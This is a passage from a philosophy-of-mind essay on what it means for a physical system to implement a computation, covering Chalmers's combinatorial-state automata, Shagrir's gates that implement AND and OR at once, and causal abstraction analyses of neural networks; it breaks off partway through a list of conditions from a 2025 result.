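A physical system implements the CSA if it meets two conditions. First, we can divide its internal state into substates [s¹, …, sⁿ], each in its own region, and map them onto the values of the corresponding components, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs. Second, under these mappings, every line of the CSA's table holds as a strong conditional. If the system were in substates that map to the old values and received an input that maps to the formal input, this would cause it to enter substates that map to the new values and produce the right output. Where a rule depends on only a few components, the conditional can mention just those.

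Suppose the umbrella device now holds a single umbrella, on a shelf that nobody refills. Its CSA has two components: *weather*, which is wet or dry, and *shelf*, which is full or empty. The inputs are still rain, sun and door, although a more elaborate version could treat the sky and the door as two components of the input, so that the door could open while it was raining. The rules are:

- Weather becomes wet on rain and dry on sun, and stays the same when the door opens.
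- Shelf goes from full to empty if the door opens while weather is wet, and otherwise stays the same.
- An umbrella comes out if the door opens while weather is wet and shelf is full, and otherwise nothing does.

A circuit still stores the weather as a voltage, and the shelf is a separate part of the device. Two components with two values each give four states, so with three inputs the table has twelve lines. These are the four for an opening door:

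| Weather and shelf before | Weather and shelf after | Output |
|---|---|---|
| wet, full | wet, empty | umbrella |
| wet, empty | wet, empty | nothing |
| dry, full | dry, full | nothing |
| dry, empty | dry, empty | nothing |

One morning it rains and then the owner leaves. The device goes from dry and full to wet and full, and then to wet and empty. It is never dry and empty, but the last line of the table must still hold. If someone drained the circuit while the shelf was empty and then opened the door, nothing should come out and neither part should change.

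An FSA with four states, one for each combination, would have the same twelve lines. The CSA is harder to implement because the mapping has to work part by part. "Wet" must be the same set of voltages whether the shelf is full or empty, and "full" must be the same condition of the shelf at every voltage. We can then combine any condition of the circuit with any condition of the shelf, including pairs that have never occurred together, and the table must still correctly describe what would happen next.

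To show how demanding this is, Chalmers considers a CSA with 1,000 components that can each take ten values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and the table allows each state only one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ successors. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy all these constraints at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰). But Putnam did not pick his mapping at random, and the recipe for the clock and dial also satisfied strong conditionals, so we need to know whether a similar recipe works for CSAs.

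### Recombining the parts

Chalmers first tries putting an input memory in every component. In the umbrella device, two strips of paper would replace the circuit and the shelf, each recording every input. Suppose we start from dry and full, and it rains. Both strips now read "rain", so we label the weather strip "wet" and the shelf strip "full". When the door opens, both strips read "rain, door", and we label them "wet" and "empty". So far the labels fit the table.

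Suppose the weather strip reads "sun", which we have labelled "dry", while the shelf strip reads "rain", which we have labelled "full". No sequence of inputs would produce this pair, but the conditionals cover it. The table requires the shelf to stay full when the door opens, but the shelf strip changes to "rain, door", which we have already labelled "empty". The shelf strip changes in the same way whatever is on the weather strip, so no labelling can make the shelf's next value depend on the weather.

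The trick can still work only if every part responds to every other part. In Chalmers's version for three components, the state [a, b, c] with input I leads to [abcI, abcI, abcI], so each region then holds a copy of what was in all three, plus the new input. If we change our two strips in the same way, the shelf strip becomes "rain, rain, door" on the wet morning and "sun, rain, door" in the recombined case, so we can label one "empty" and the other "full". Each new record contains the complete previous state, so the writer of the mapping can look up what the table requires next. Different previous states always leave different records, so no record needs two labels.

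But the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. If a CSA has n components with k possible values each, then each component must be able to take kⁿ values after one step and k to the power n² after two. The system grows by a factor of n at each step. A brain has far more than three parts, and Chalmers estimates that a system that imitated one in this way would reach the limits of the universe within the equivalent of a fraction of a second of the brain's life. A region could keep its record short by discarding whatever made no difference later, but a mechanism that could do this would already have much of the causal structure that the table describes.

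The growth argument is strongest for large automata and long runs. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, mentions that a typical wall has more than 10²⁵ atoms. If each of 10²⁵ atoms could store one symbol, and each component started with a single symbol, an imitation of a three-component CSA would fill the wall after about fifty steps. An imitation of a 1,000-component CSA would fill it after eight. A wall might therefore imitate a very small CSA briefly, but it could not run WordStar or imitate a brain this way.

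Chalmers admits that the exploding systems satisfy his definition, although he thinks that probably none is physically possible. He would rather exclude them because they seem to lack the right causal structure, though one could instead accept that a system so vast contains every computation, as the library in Borges's story contains every possible book. To exclude them, he suggests adding a "uniformity" clause to the definition, which would require a uniform causal mechanism behind each line of the table. In the umbrella device, the same latch could release the umbrella on every wet morning, whereas the strips would go from "wet, full" to "wet, empty" through countless different records.

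Chalmers does not say exactly how such a clause would work, and it is hard to see how it could. The strips do have a uniform mechanism, since they only copy. But the records we label "full" have nothing in common except their entries in the table. To exclude the strips, the clause would have to restrict which physical states we may group together, and Chalmers declined to rely on that kind of restriction against Putnam. He leaves both this clause and the requirement of causal relevance for future work.

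### Separate regions

The growth argument depends on giving each component its own region. Without that rule, any system that implements the corresponding FSA also implements the CSA. Suppose a device has the right inputs and outputs, and implements the four-state FSA with a single input record and a dial. We can define "wet" as any physical state labelled "wet and full" or "wet and empty", and "full" as any labelled "wet and full" or "dry and full". Every line of the CSA's table then holds because the matching line of the FSA's table does. But weather and shelf are only two ways of sorting the same physical states, and the device has no two parts that interact.

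Sprevak shows that the formal difference between the two kinds of automaton is small. Suppose we number dry and wet 1 and 2, number empty and full the same way, and use these numbers as exponents of 2 and 3 respectively. Wet and full becomes 2² × 3² = 36, wet and empty becomes 12, dry and full 18, and dry and empty 6. An FSA with these four numbers as its states has the same transitions as the CSA, so we seem to have one automaton in two notations. Sprevak concludes that Chalmers's answer to Putnam depends mostly on the requirement that the parts be independent, and he thinks this requirement still needs a satisfactory explanation.

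Requiring separate regions is a clear rule, but it excludes some real computers. Chalmers gives the example of virtual memory, where a computer puts data wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to the location, so one variable may occupy different places at different times. Sprevak adds that radio signals at different frequencies can share the same space. In a mercury delay line, an early form of computer memory, pulses travel through the same column of mercury and the computer distinguishes them by their timing. Brains could be similar, since two memories stored across the same neurons would not have separate regions, even though each neuron does.

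Chalmers suggests either finding a looser test of independence or defining implementation in two stages. In the two-stage version, the computer with virtual memory implements a more complex CSA, which includes the pointers and obeys the regions rule, and this CSA is related to the simpler one in some purely mathematical way. That relation would need limits. If any way of decoding one automaton's states into another's were allowed, we could factorise the numbers 36, 12, 18 and 6 to recover weather and shelf, and the original problem would return.

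Sprevak also argues that requiring separate regions is not enough to block Putnam's argument. He divides an ordinary physical system into adjoining regions. By that argument, each region runs any FSA we like. We can treat the conditions at the shared borders as signals between the regions, and interpret them so that each region seems to respond to its neighbours as the CSA requires. Sprevak says it is not hard to give the transitions counterfactual force as well, but he does not carry out the construction.

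It looks harder than he suggests. If each region has only a clock and a dial, its next state can't depend on its neighbours' states. If each region instead records everything that crosses its borders, and enough crosses to reveal the neighbours' states, the records will grow as they did before. Sprevak's construction therefore threatens the regions rule taken alone, but no one has shown that it satisfies both that rule and the strong conditionals.

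Sprevak thinks that parts count as independent because of what they represent. Chalmers refuses to build representation into implementation because he thinks the notion of content is so poorly understood that it needs a foundation itself. He also points out that a physical system could implement a Turing machine with randomly chosen rules even if the machine had no sensible interpretation. Sprevak's view also creates a problem for anyone who hopes to read the woman's beliefs from her wiring diagram. If we had to know what her neurons represent before we could say what they compute, we could not use the computation to discover what they represent.

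### Steps and algorithms

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that the CSA is not a model of computation in the usual sense. A description of a Turing machine displays an algorithm by breaking a task into elementary steps. A CSA need not do this, because a component's rule can be any function of the whole previous state. For example, 100 components could hold the digits of a number, and the rule for another could set it to 1 if the number is prime and 0 otherwise. This CSA tests for primality in a single step, but its rules don't include a method for doing so. Brown also objects that, without further restrictions, CSAs can "compute" uncomputable functions. Brown's *Implementation and Indeterminacy* (2004), which presents an earlier version of the argument, adds that CSAs are too loosely related to physical implementations.

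Chalmers had accepted that CSAs with infinitely many components need restrictions to stop their states and rules from encoding infinite information, but he did not specify them. Finite CSAs don't have this problem, since a table can list all the values of any function on a finite set. Chalmers derives a brain's CSA from the actual pattern of interaction among its parts, so a CSA derived from the woman's neurons would test for primes in one step only if some neuron did. Brown's objection therefore seems more damaging to the CSA as a general language for algorithms than as a description of a particular brain.

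Brown also suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations, much like those that CSAs were supposed to avoid. This matters because Chalmers offers an inputless CSA as a possible basis for the mind of a person who cannot sense or move. If Brown is right, Chalmers can still count stimulation of that person's visual cortex as input. But the growth argument does not depend on inputs, so a trivial implementation would seem to need either a very short run or a looser standard of independence.

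Sprevak's complaint about generality overlaps with Brown's. Chalmers holds that we can find the implementation conditions for any Turing machine or program by redescribing it as a CSA. Sprevak replies that this translation may preserve what a machine computes without preserving how it does so. A Turing machine has a head, which controls what happens, and a tape, which holds the data, and designers can choose between a simple head with an elaborate tape and an elaborate head with a simple tape. In the CSA, the head and the squares of the tape are all components of the same kind. A Turing machine also has to pass over every square between square 1 and square 15,000 to get from one to the other, whereas any component of a CSA can depend on any other in a single step.

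We could add further labels to the CSA to mark these differences, but Sprevak thinks other architectures would need different and often incompatible additions. His examples include ACT-R, a model of cognition that separates declarative from procedural knowledge, and MOSAIC, a model of motor control with continuous quantities and no common clock. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) generalises the CSA to cover analogue computation, which might accommodate MOSAIC's quantities but would not by itself capture how MOSAIC organises control. Chalmers concedes that translation involves some arbitrary choices, such as whether writing a symbol and moving the head count as one transition or two, but he thinks these choices matter little.

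The translation leaves out the difference between data and control, which may matter more for beliefs and desires. That difference resembles the one between what a person believes and the planner that acts on it. If a CSA represents head and tape in the same way, it will also represent a belief and a planner in the same way. Any difference between them would have to come from the pattern of causes and effects, because the CSA's list of components does not record it.

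Sprevak's remaining worry is that nobody has explained what a mapping is. A mapping relates physical states to mathematical objects, so he asks whether the theory requires such objects to exist, and whether the relation might depend on minds. This seems less serious than his other objections. We can state all twelve conditionals for the umbrella device in terms of voltages, doors and shelves, without mentioning an abstract automaton. The mapping is a convenient way to say that this device and another one, perhaps made of brass wheels, follow the same pattern.

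### Causal topology

Chalmers calls this pattern the system's *causal topology*, meaning how its parts interact, regardless of what they are made of. A brain would keep its causal topology if we moved it, stretched it or replaced a neuron with a chip that responds in the same way. Most properties do not survive such changes. For example, an aeroplane on the ground may have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it is no longer flying. Chalmers argues that most mental properties do survive. For belief, he relies on Lewis's definitions, since systems with the same causal topology have states with the same causal roles. He makes an exception for whatever the environment contributes. For example, a person no longer knows that something is true if we move her to a place where it is false.

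If Chalmers is right, a silicon copy of the woman's brain, in the same surroundings, would believe and want whatever she does. But if her neurons could fill Lewis's roles in two ways, the chips could fill them in the same two ways.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) points out that a system's causal structure need not depend on an observer just because our labels for its states do. But an objective structure does not make the labels objective. The umbrella device satisfies its twelve conditionals whether we call the circuit's component "weather", "readiness to hand over an umbrella" or "component 1". Chalmers's definition requires only that the component have two values, occupy its own region and change as the table specifies.

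## Systems that implement two automata at once

As Geiger and colleagues remark, philosophers have generally presumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would defeat triviality arguments. Chalmers's conditions stop a wall from running WordStar, but they don't guarantee that a system implements only one automaton. A laptop running a spreadsheet also implements many simpler automata, which we find by ignoring some of the detail. These are compatible, because each describes part of what the fullest description covers.

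A system that implements two automata of equal size, neither a simplification of the other, is more troubling. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes electrical components from which an engineer could build such a system. He accepts Chalmers's reply to Putnam and agrees that very few physical systems implement an automaton complex enough for a mind, but he worries about the systems that do.

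### A gate with three voltage bands

A logic gate takes 0s and 1s as inputs and outputs a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. In a real circuit, 0 and 1 stand for two different ranges of voltage.

Shagrir's gate P has two inputs. It emits 5–10 volts (high) if both inputs exceed 5 volts, 0–2.5 volts (low) if both are under 2.5 volts, and 2.5–5 volts (middle) otherwise. We can group these voltages into 0s and 1s in two ways, by drawing the line at 5 volts or at 2.5 volts.

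| Input voltages | Output voltage | Line at 5 volts | Line at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the line at 5 volts, every row fits an AND gate. With the line at 2.5 volts, every row fits an OR gate.

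The table covers every pair of voltages, including pairs the gate never receives, so the strong conditionals hold under both groupings. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 7 volts, and the output is in the middle range. If someone lowered the 7 to 1, the output would stay in the middle range. That counts as 0 for an AND gate with its line at 5 volts and as 1 for an OR gate with its line at 2.5, and each is the correct output for that gate. If someone instead raised the 3 to 6, both gates should output 1, and the output would go above 5 volts, which counts as 1 under both groupings.

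P does not need a clock, a dial or a record of its inputs. Each of Shagrir's groups is an unbroken range of a single physical quantity, whereas Putnam grouped whatever states his rock happened to pass through. We could also write down both of Shagrir's mappings before anyone built the gate.

Swapping 0 and 1 throughout the table for AND gives the table for OR, so an ordinary AND gate becomes an OR gate if we call the high voltage 0. Shagrir credits Sprevak with a more elegant version of the result that does without the middle band. The swap may suggest that AND and OR differ only in name. If the two automata differed only in this way, they would have the same structure and a functionalist could ignore the difference.

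### Chains of gates

To answer this suspicion, Shagrir introduces another gate, S, which emits a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if at least one is low, and a middle voltage otherwise. S is an AND gate wherever we draw the line. He then connects four gates in the order S, P, S, P. The chain is four ANDs if the line is at 5 volts, and AND, OR, AND, OR if it is at 2.5 volts.

Suppose each gate after the first takes the previous gate's output and one new input. The chain then has five inputs, which can take 32 combinations of 0s and 1s. A chain of four ANDs outputs 1 for only one of these combinations, while the alternating chain outputs 1 for 21 of them. Swapping the names of 0 and 1 on any of the wires could change the count for the four ANDs from 1 to 31, but never to 21. The two automata therefore have different structures, although each has four gates. Shagrir measures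 size by the number of gates and the amount of memory, and notes that we can group the 0s and 1s in a memory in the same way as those on a wire.

S also allows one automaton to be in two states at once. If both inputs to S are 3 volts, its output is about 3 volts too. If the line between 0 and 1 is at 5 volts, S is an AND gate that has received two 0s and output a 0. If the line is at 2.5 volts, S is an AND gate that has received two 1s and output a 1. A large circuit of such gates could implement the same automaton twice, with the two instances in different total states.

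Shagrir thinks we could pair an automaton of any size with another of the same size in this way, although he says he has no proof. One of his examples doesn't work as he describes it, because it requires a gate, Q, to produce incompatible outputs. Q should be an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, when voltages above 5 count as 1. It should be a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1, when voltages above 2.5 count as 1. Suppose Q receives 3 and 7 volts. Only one input exceeds 5 volts, so XOR requires an output above 5. But both inputs exceed 2.5 volts, so NAND requires an output below 2.5.

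A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, has the same problem. An input of 3 volts would have to produce a high voltage under one grouping and a low voltage under the other. We can fix this by drawing the line between 0 and 1 at different voltages on different wires, since Chalmers's definition gives each component its own mapping. Suppose a gate turns low voltages into high ones and high into low, but leaves middle voltages unchanged. It is a NOT gate if we draw the line at 5 volts for its input and 2.5 for its output, and also if we draw it at 2.5 for its input and 5 for its output.

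Shagrir also allows gates with more than three voltage bands, and four are enough to pair any two gates. One mapping could divide voltages by whether they are above 5 volts, and the other by whether they are between 2.5 and 7.5. Each of the four combinations of values then has its own band, so an engineer could choose each output voltage to suit both gates. The second mapping is less natural than Shagrir's original ones, however, because it groups 1 volt with 9 volts.

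Chalmers's thesis of computational sufficiency is that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind. If this is true, an engineer could build an object that implements two such automata and so has two minds. She could also build an object that implements the same automaton twice, so that one mind experiences a ball as wholly red while the other experiences it as wholly blue. Neither mind would have contradictory experiences or need to be aware of the other.

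Shagrir claims only that the laws of nature allow such systems and that we could probably build them, though he expects his gates to be expensive and inefficient. He does not say that ordinary brains are like this, and he is willing to assume that physical systems often implement only one automaton of their size.

*Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* argues for the much broader claim that a computation on one input encodes the computations on all other possible inputs, and supplies a program to illustrate this. It concludes that any computer with a mind has many minds at once, unaware of one another. Shagrir's argument is easier to assess because anyone can check the tables for his gates line by line, and it does not depend on reading one computation out of the results of another.

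### Restricting how we group states

In *Triviality arguments against functionalism*, Godfrey-Smith suggests that the physical states we group together should be physically similar, and that an automaton's components should correspond to independent parts of the system. The similarity requirement would exclude the mapping that groups 1 volt with 9 volts, as well as Putnam's rock and Chalmers's input recorders.

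Godfrey-Smith's own triviality argument shows why some such limit is needed. If we could group a complex object's internal states however we liked, we could give almost any such object the functional organisation of a person by changing only the outer layers that handle its inputs and outputs. The interior would then not distinguish a thinker from a bucket of water in the sun, an example that goes back to Ian Hinckfuss in the 1970s. In a summary among his *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith describes the threat as a dilemma. Either functional descriptions apply trivially to any complex system, or they are no more informative than descriptions of behaviour.

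The similarity requirement makes implementation depend partly on what a system is made of, because that affects whether its states are physically similar. This conflicts with many functionalists' view that functional descriptions are autonomous, meaning that we can give them without considering what a system is made of. Godfrey-Smith concludes that functionalists can resist triviality arguments only if they revise their views about this autonomy.

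Shagrir accepts both of Godfrey-Smith's requirements and points out that his construction meets them. His gates are separate parts, and each group is a range of neighbouring voltages. Similarity does not favour either way of dividing the voltages, since 4 volts is as close to 2 volts as it is to 6, and the gate responds to it differently from both. The requirements therefore limit which automata we can pair, but they don't distinguish AND from OR in P, or one automaton from the other in the chain S-P-S-P.

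Godfrey-Smith prefers a gradient between more and less natural implementations to a sharp boundary. Brian Tomasik quotes this approvingly in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, where he suggests counting every interpretation of a system and giving more weight to those that are simple, reliable and counterfactually robust. He would calculate a system's moral value by multiplying the value of each computation by its weight and adding up the results. The two lines on P would get much the same weight. If one automaton wanted to leave the house and the other wanted to stay in, we might be able to use Tomasik's sum to work out how much each desire matters, but we could not use it to work out which desire was the system's.

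### Fixing a physical theory

Scheutz also thinks that grouping matters more than counterfactuals. In a 2001 paper that Shagrir discusses at length, Scheutz warns that without limits on grouping, a simple, finite, deterministic system might count as carrying out complex, infinite computations. Shagrir cites a 1990 result by the physicist Christopher Moore, who showed that a single particle bouncing between flat and parabolic mirrors can embody a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The digits of the particle's coordinates encode the machine's tape and table of instructions.

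Scheutz therefore starts with an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, and uses only that theory's existing groupings. A rock might implement a complex automaton under the categories of quantum mechanics, but would presumably implement only very simple ones under the categories of a theory about everyday objects. For a given grouping, Scheutz then defines the system's *characteristic automaton*, which captures all of its causal structure at that level. The system implements another automaton only if that automaton is no more complex than the characteristic one, which roughly means that anything that implements the characteristic automaton also implements the other.

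Shagrir calls this an important improvement on Chalmers's theory, but he doesn't think it rescues the thesis that the right automaton is enough for a mind. An engineer can choose circuit theory because she knows what the device is for and wants it to be easy to build and use. A functionalist has to explain, without mentioning thoughts or purposes, why a particular physical theory is the right one. If we described people with one theory and rocks with another because people have minds and rocks don't, we would be arguing in a circle.

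The limit on complexity does not exclude Shagrir's gates either. P's characteristic automaton is a gate with three values, one for each band. Any system that implements this gate also implements AND and OR, so under Scheutz's theory, P implements all three.

One could go further than Scheutz and say that a system's mind depends only on its characteristic automaton. This would leave each system with one automaton at a given level of description, which is what we were looking for. Shagrir dismisses the idea as ad hoc, because it implies that a woman would no longer have her mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

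This objection seems too quick. If her neurons have always had three states, a defender could say that she has a mind but we were wrong about which automaton gives her one. But the defender would have to explain why the extra state matters. Suppose two people's brains work in the same way except that a few of one person's neurons have a third state, which makes no difference to anything she says or does. It seems odd to insist that their minds differ. The third state wouldn't matter on a principle Chalmers considered, that a mind depends on the simplest automaton sufficient for the behaviour. But we can't use that principle to choose between the two chains in S-P-S-P, since neither implements the other.

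### Tying inputs and outputs to the world

Perhaps we should look at what the gate is connected to. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a system that we can interpret as AND or OR depending on what uses its output. If P's output goes to a motor that moves an arm whenever it receives more than 2.5 volts, it's natural to set the threshold at 2.5 volts and call P an OR gate. If the motor needs more than 5 volts, P seems to be an AND gate.

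Shagrir agrees that this settles some cases. But he imagines a different motor, which doesn't move the arm below 2.5 volts, moves it a little between 2.5 and 5, and moves it a lot above 5. We then have to decide whether a small movement counts as a movement, which is the same problem we had with the wire. The problem also arises inside the chain, where P's output goes to another gate that responds differently to each of the three voltage bands.

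One could specify the inputs and outputs physically, for example as particular currents or limb movements. Shagrir objects that this conflicts with Chalmers's view that a computation depends on a system's causal topology and not on its materials, and that it risks the collapse into behaviourism that Putnam described. He also argues that if the physics of the movement is part of the computation, a robot with metal arms could never compute the same thing as a person with arms of flesh and bone. He allows that the two kinds of arm might share some more general physical property.

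Shagrir also considers Piccinini's suggestion that we can't say what a mechanism computes without knowing its function and how it interacts with its surroundings. Those surroundings might extend no further than a computer's keyboard and display, or a person's sensory receptors and muscle fibres.

Shagrir sees two ways to understand this. On the first, the system implements both automata, but only the one with the right links to the world gives rise to a mind. He considers this position viable, but it abandons the thesis that implementing the right automaton is sufficient for a mind. On the second, the links to the world are part of the automaton. We then have to group external events too, either by their function, which permits a larger version of the same construction, or by their physical properties, which brings back the problem of the metal arms.

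Piccinini was not defending Chalmers's thesis, and we need not defend it to ask what a particular woman believes. We know which receptors affect her neurons and which muscles those neurons control. If her muscle fibres responded only to signals above a certain strength, that would be a good reason to group signals by whether they exceed that strength. But Shagrir's graded motor is a real difficulty, because people also act in degrees, squeezing a hand gently or hard and speaking quietly or loudly. And agreeing on how to group inputs and outputs would not always settle what happens in between, as Chalmers's primality tester shows.

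Shagrir later drew a more positive conclusion from simultaneous implementation. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), he argues that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. On this view, P is an AND gate if its job is to report that two alarms have both gone off. For someone trying to read a brain, this has the same drawback as Sprevak's similar proposal. *Computation in Context* (2024) holds that implementation is relative to a scheme for labelling physical states, but that there can be good reasons to prefer one scheme to another. This is plausible for a circuit with a known use. For a brain, the reasons would have to include something about its function or surroundings, since Shagrir's gates satisfy every causal condition under both schemes.

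### Two minds in one object

Chalmers had already considered that one object might implement two independent automata, each sufficient for a mind, and he did not see this as a problem. His example is a powerful future computer running two complex AI programs at once. We would expect two minds in that case, so he suggests that mental properties belong to a pair of a system and a CSA rather than to the system alone.

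He uses the same idea to answer Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a program, and argued that running the program doesn't produce understanding. Chalmers replies that the room contains two causal systems. The man's brain implements one CSA and the marks on his pieces of paper implement another, so the man's failure to understand Chinese isn't evidence about the mind associated with the paper.

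In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), Shagrir argues that the possibility of two minds counts against the thesis that implies it. He argues that this possibility creates epistemological problems, undermines the assumption that the mental depends on the physical, and casts doubt on whether the thesis can be a foundation for cognitive science. The epistemological problems arise because the additional minds would be deluded and their decisions would have no effect on what happened.

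The two programs on Chalmers's computer can use different parts of its memory, and an engineer can stop one and leave the other running. In Shagrir's circuit, however, the same voltages on the same wires belong to both automata. The two automata's values can still vary independently to some extent. Raising a wire from 1 volt to 3 changes its value from 0 to 1 under one grouping and leaves it at 0 under the other. But with three bands, one of the four combinations of values is impossible, because a wire can't be above 5 volts and below 2.5 at the same time. It is therefore less obvious that we should count two minds here than with the two programs.

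Chalmers's reply is nevertheless consistent. If minds belong to pairs, it doesn't follow that one mind both wants and doesn't want the same thing. But the reply does mean that "what does this brain want?" may be an incomplete question, because the brain may have two minds and the question doesn't specify which one.

Suppose the woman's neurons worked like Shagrir's gates. Her brain would implement an automaton that wants to catch the nine o'clock train under one grouping, and one that wants to stay in bed under the other. On Chalmers's view, both desires are real, and each belongs to a different pair. We could use a complete wiring diagram to find both desires, but not to determine which one was hers.

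We would naturally choose the automaton whose decisions match what her body does. If her leg muscles contract only when they receive more than 5 volts, and the automaton with its line at 5 volts has decided to leave for the station, then that automaton's desires explain why she is running. This approach uses Piccinini's links to the world without denying that the other automaton exists or has a mind. It seems the best available way to tell what the woman wants, but it works only where her muscles and senses favour one grouping. It also leaves a second subject in her head, whose desires might matter morally even if they never cause any movement.

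### How many automata remain

A critic might say that we have concentrated on odd cases, and that the counterfactual requirement succeeds because it excludes so much. The philosophical writer Mike Johnson and the commenter Alex Mennen debated this online after Johnson's essay on whether suffering has an objective definition. Johnson objected that functionalism lacks a one-to-one correspondence between physical and computational processes. Mennen replied that he had never claimed there was one, and thought only that we can reasonably interpret most physical processes as carrying out a very limited set of computations.

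Tomasik pointed out an argument that supports Mennen by counting automata. The counterfactual requirement limits a system to at most a vanishingly small fraction of the automata it could implement if we could "repurpose" its causal structure as needed, so that any part could count as doing whatever a given automaton required.

Shagrir's gate, P, is a simple example. We can label its three voltage bands with 0s and 1s in six ways, if we use both digits and label inputs and outputs alike. Two of the six fail because they give low and high the same digit. Two low inputs produce a low output, but one low and one high input produce a middle output, so the same input digits would sometimes give 0 and sometimes 1. The other four make P either an AND gate or an OR gate, so P implements two of the 16 possible gates with two inputs and one output.

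The fraction shrinks very quickly as circuits grow. Nine P gates can combine ten inputs into one output. There are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways for an output to depend on ten inputs. If we use the same grouping on every wire, the circuit still implements exactly two of them. With the line at 5 volts, it outputs 1 only if all ten inputs are 1, and with the line at 2.5 volts, it outputs 1 if any input is 1.

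Causal and counterfactual constraints on implementation are a good answer to Putnam. If a certain kind of computation is characteristic of thinking, then the claim that an object performs it is substantive and testable, because most objects will fail the test. The argument starts by treating physical systems as digital automata. Johnson thought this was a large assumption to make about a brain, whose levels of organisation are hard to separate.

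Even if we grant the assumption, a small fraction of an enormous number of automata can still be more than one. This will not satisfy someone who demands that a system implement exactly one automaton, or close to it. Whether that demand is reasonable depends on what we want to know. To show that rocks don't think, we only need to show that they implement none of the automata that thinking requires. But suppose a doctor needs to know whether a patient wants an operation. If the patient's brain implemented just two automata of the relevant size, and only one of them corresponded to wanting the operation, learning that counterfactual constraints excluded all the others would not help the doctor.

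## Implementation as causal abstraction in neural networks

Nobody can check whether a living brain implements two automata at once, because nobody can record every neuron or change its activity at will. Researchers can do both with an artificial neural network, a program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. A researcher can read every activation, overwrite any of them and run the rest of the network to see what changes. Geiger and colleagues therefore use these networks to test ideas about implementation that philosophers developed with brains in mind.

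### Causal models

Their theory describes both the physical system and the computation as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. The mathematics comes largely from *Causal Abstraction* (2023), and researchers have used the same approach to study weather patterns and human brains.

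The main example is a circuit for the child's task of judging whether two pairs of pictures match in the same way. Four inputs, A₁ to A₄, stand for the pictures, and each is 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output, C, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, so the circuit answers yes when both pairs match or neither does.

An *intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism, usually with a constant. If we hold B₂ at 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C indicates whether the first pair matches. In an *interchange intervention*, the constant is the value the variable would have had on another input. An experimenter runs a network on one input, copies part of its state into a run on another input, and observes the output.

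An abstract model H is a *constructive abstraction* of a detailed model L if we can group the variables of L, with one group for each variable of H and perhaps some left over, and map the values of each group onto the values of its variable so that interventions agree. Let τ be the combined mapping, and let ω(i) be the intervention on H that corresponds to an intervention i on L. Then for every such i:

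τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i)

Geiger and colleagues design a small network that has the matching circuit as a constructive abstraction. One unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first two inputs. Both units output 0 if the inputs match, and exactly one outputs 0 if they differ. We can therefore group the two units as B₁ and count B₁ as 1 when the units are equal. Another two units make up B₂.

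This is close to Chalmers's rule that each component of a CSA must have its own region. But training seldom produces networks organized this way. One unit might hold the sum of two quantities and another their difference, so neither quantity has its own unit. Networks trained on the matching task were like this. No grouping of their units revealed the circuit, but researchers found it when they rotated the axes along which they measured a layer's activations.

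### A second circuit

Rotation is one kind of *translation*, which replaces a system's variables with new ones using a reversible function. Some translations change much more than rotation does. In a second circuit for the matching task, D₁, like B₁, is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and C copies D₂. No variable records whether the second pair matches, and nothing depends on D₁.

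We can still translate this circuit into the first one. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. This gives B₂ the right value because the final answer is yes only when both pairs match or neither does.

The two circuits respond differently to an ordinary intervention. Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not.

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, C = 0 | D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0, C = 0 |
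| **Set B₁ or D₁ to 0** | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, C = 1 | D₁ = 0, D₂ = 0, C = 0 |

This does not by itself show that the two circuits carry out different algorithms. Under the translation, setting D₁ to 0 changes B₂ from 0 to 1 as well as changing B₁, and the first circuit would also output 0 if we changed both variables. To change B₁ alone, we have to set D₁ to 0 and rewire D₂ so that it outputs 1 exactly when the second pair differs. If we allow compound interventions like this, the second circuit behaves as the first would under every corresponding intervention.

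Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. Whether a system meets this definition depends on which translations we permit. For example, the second circuit implements the first if we permit all translations, but not if we permit none.

### Every network implements every algorithm

Putting no limit on translations has drastic consequences. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a neural network then implements every algorithm for the task it performs, provided that five conditions hold:

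- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list, as we can with all finite strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
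- The network solves the task, so its outputs are the same as the algorithm's.

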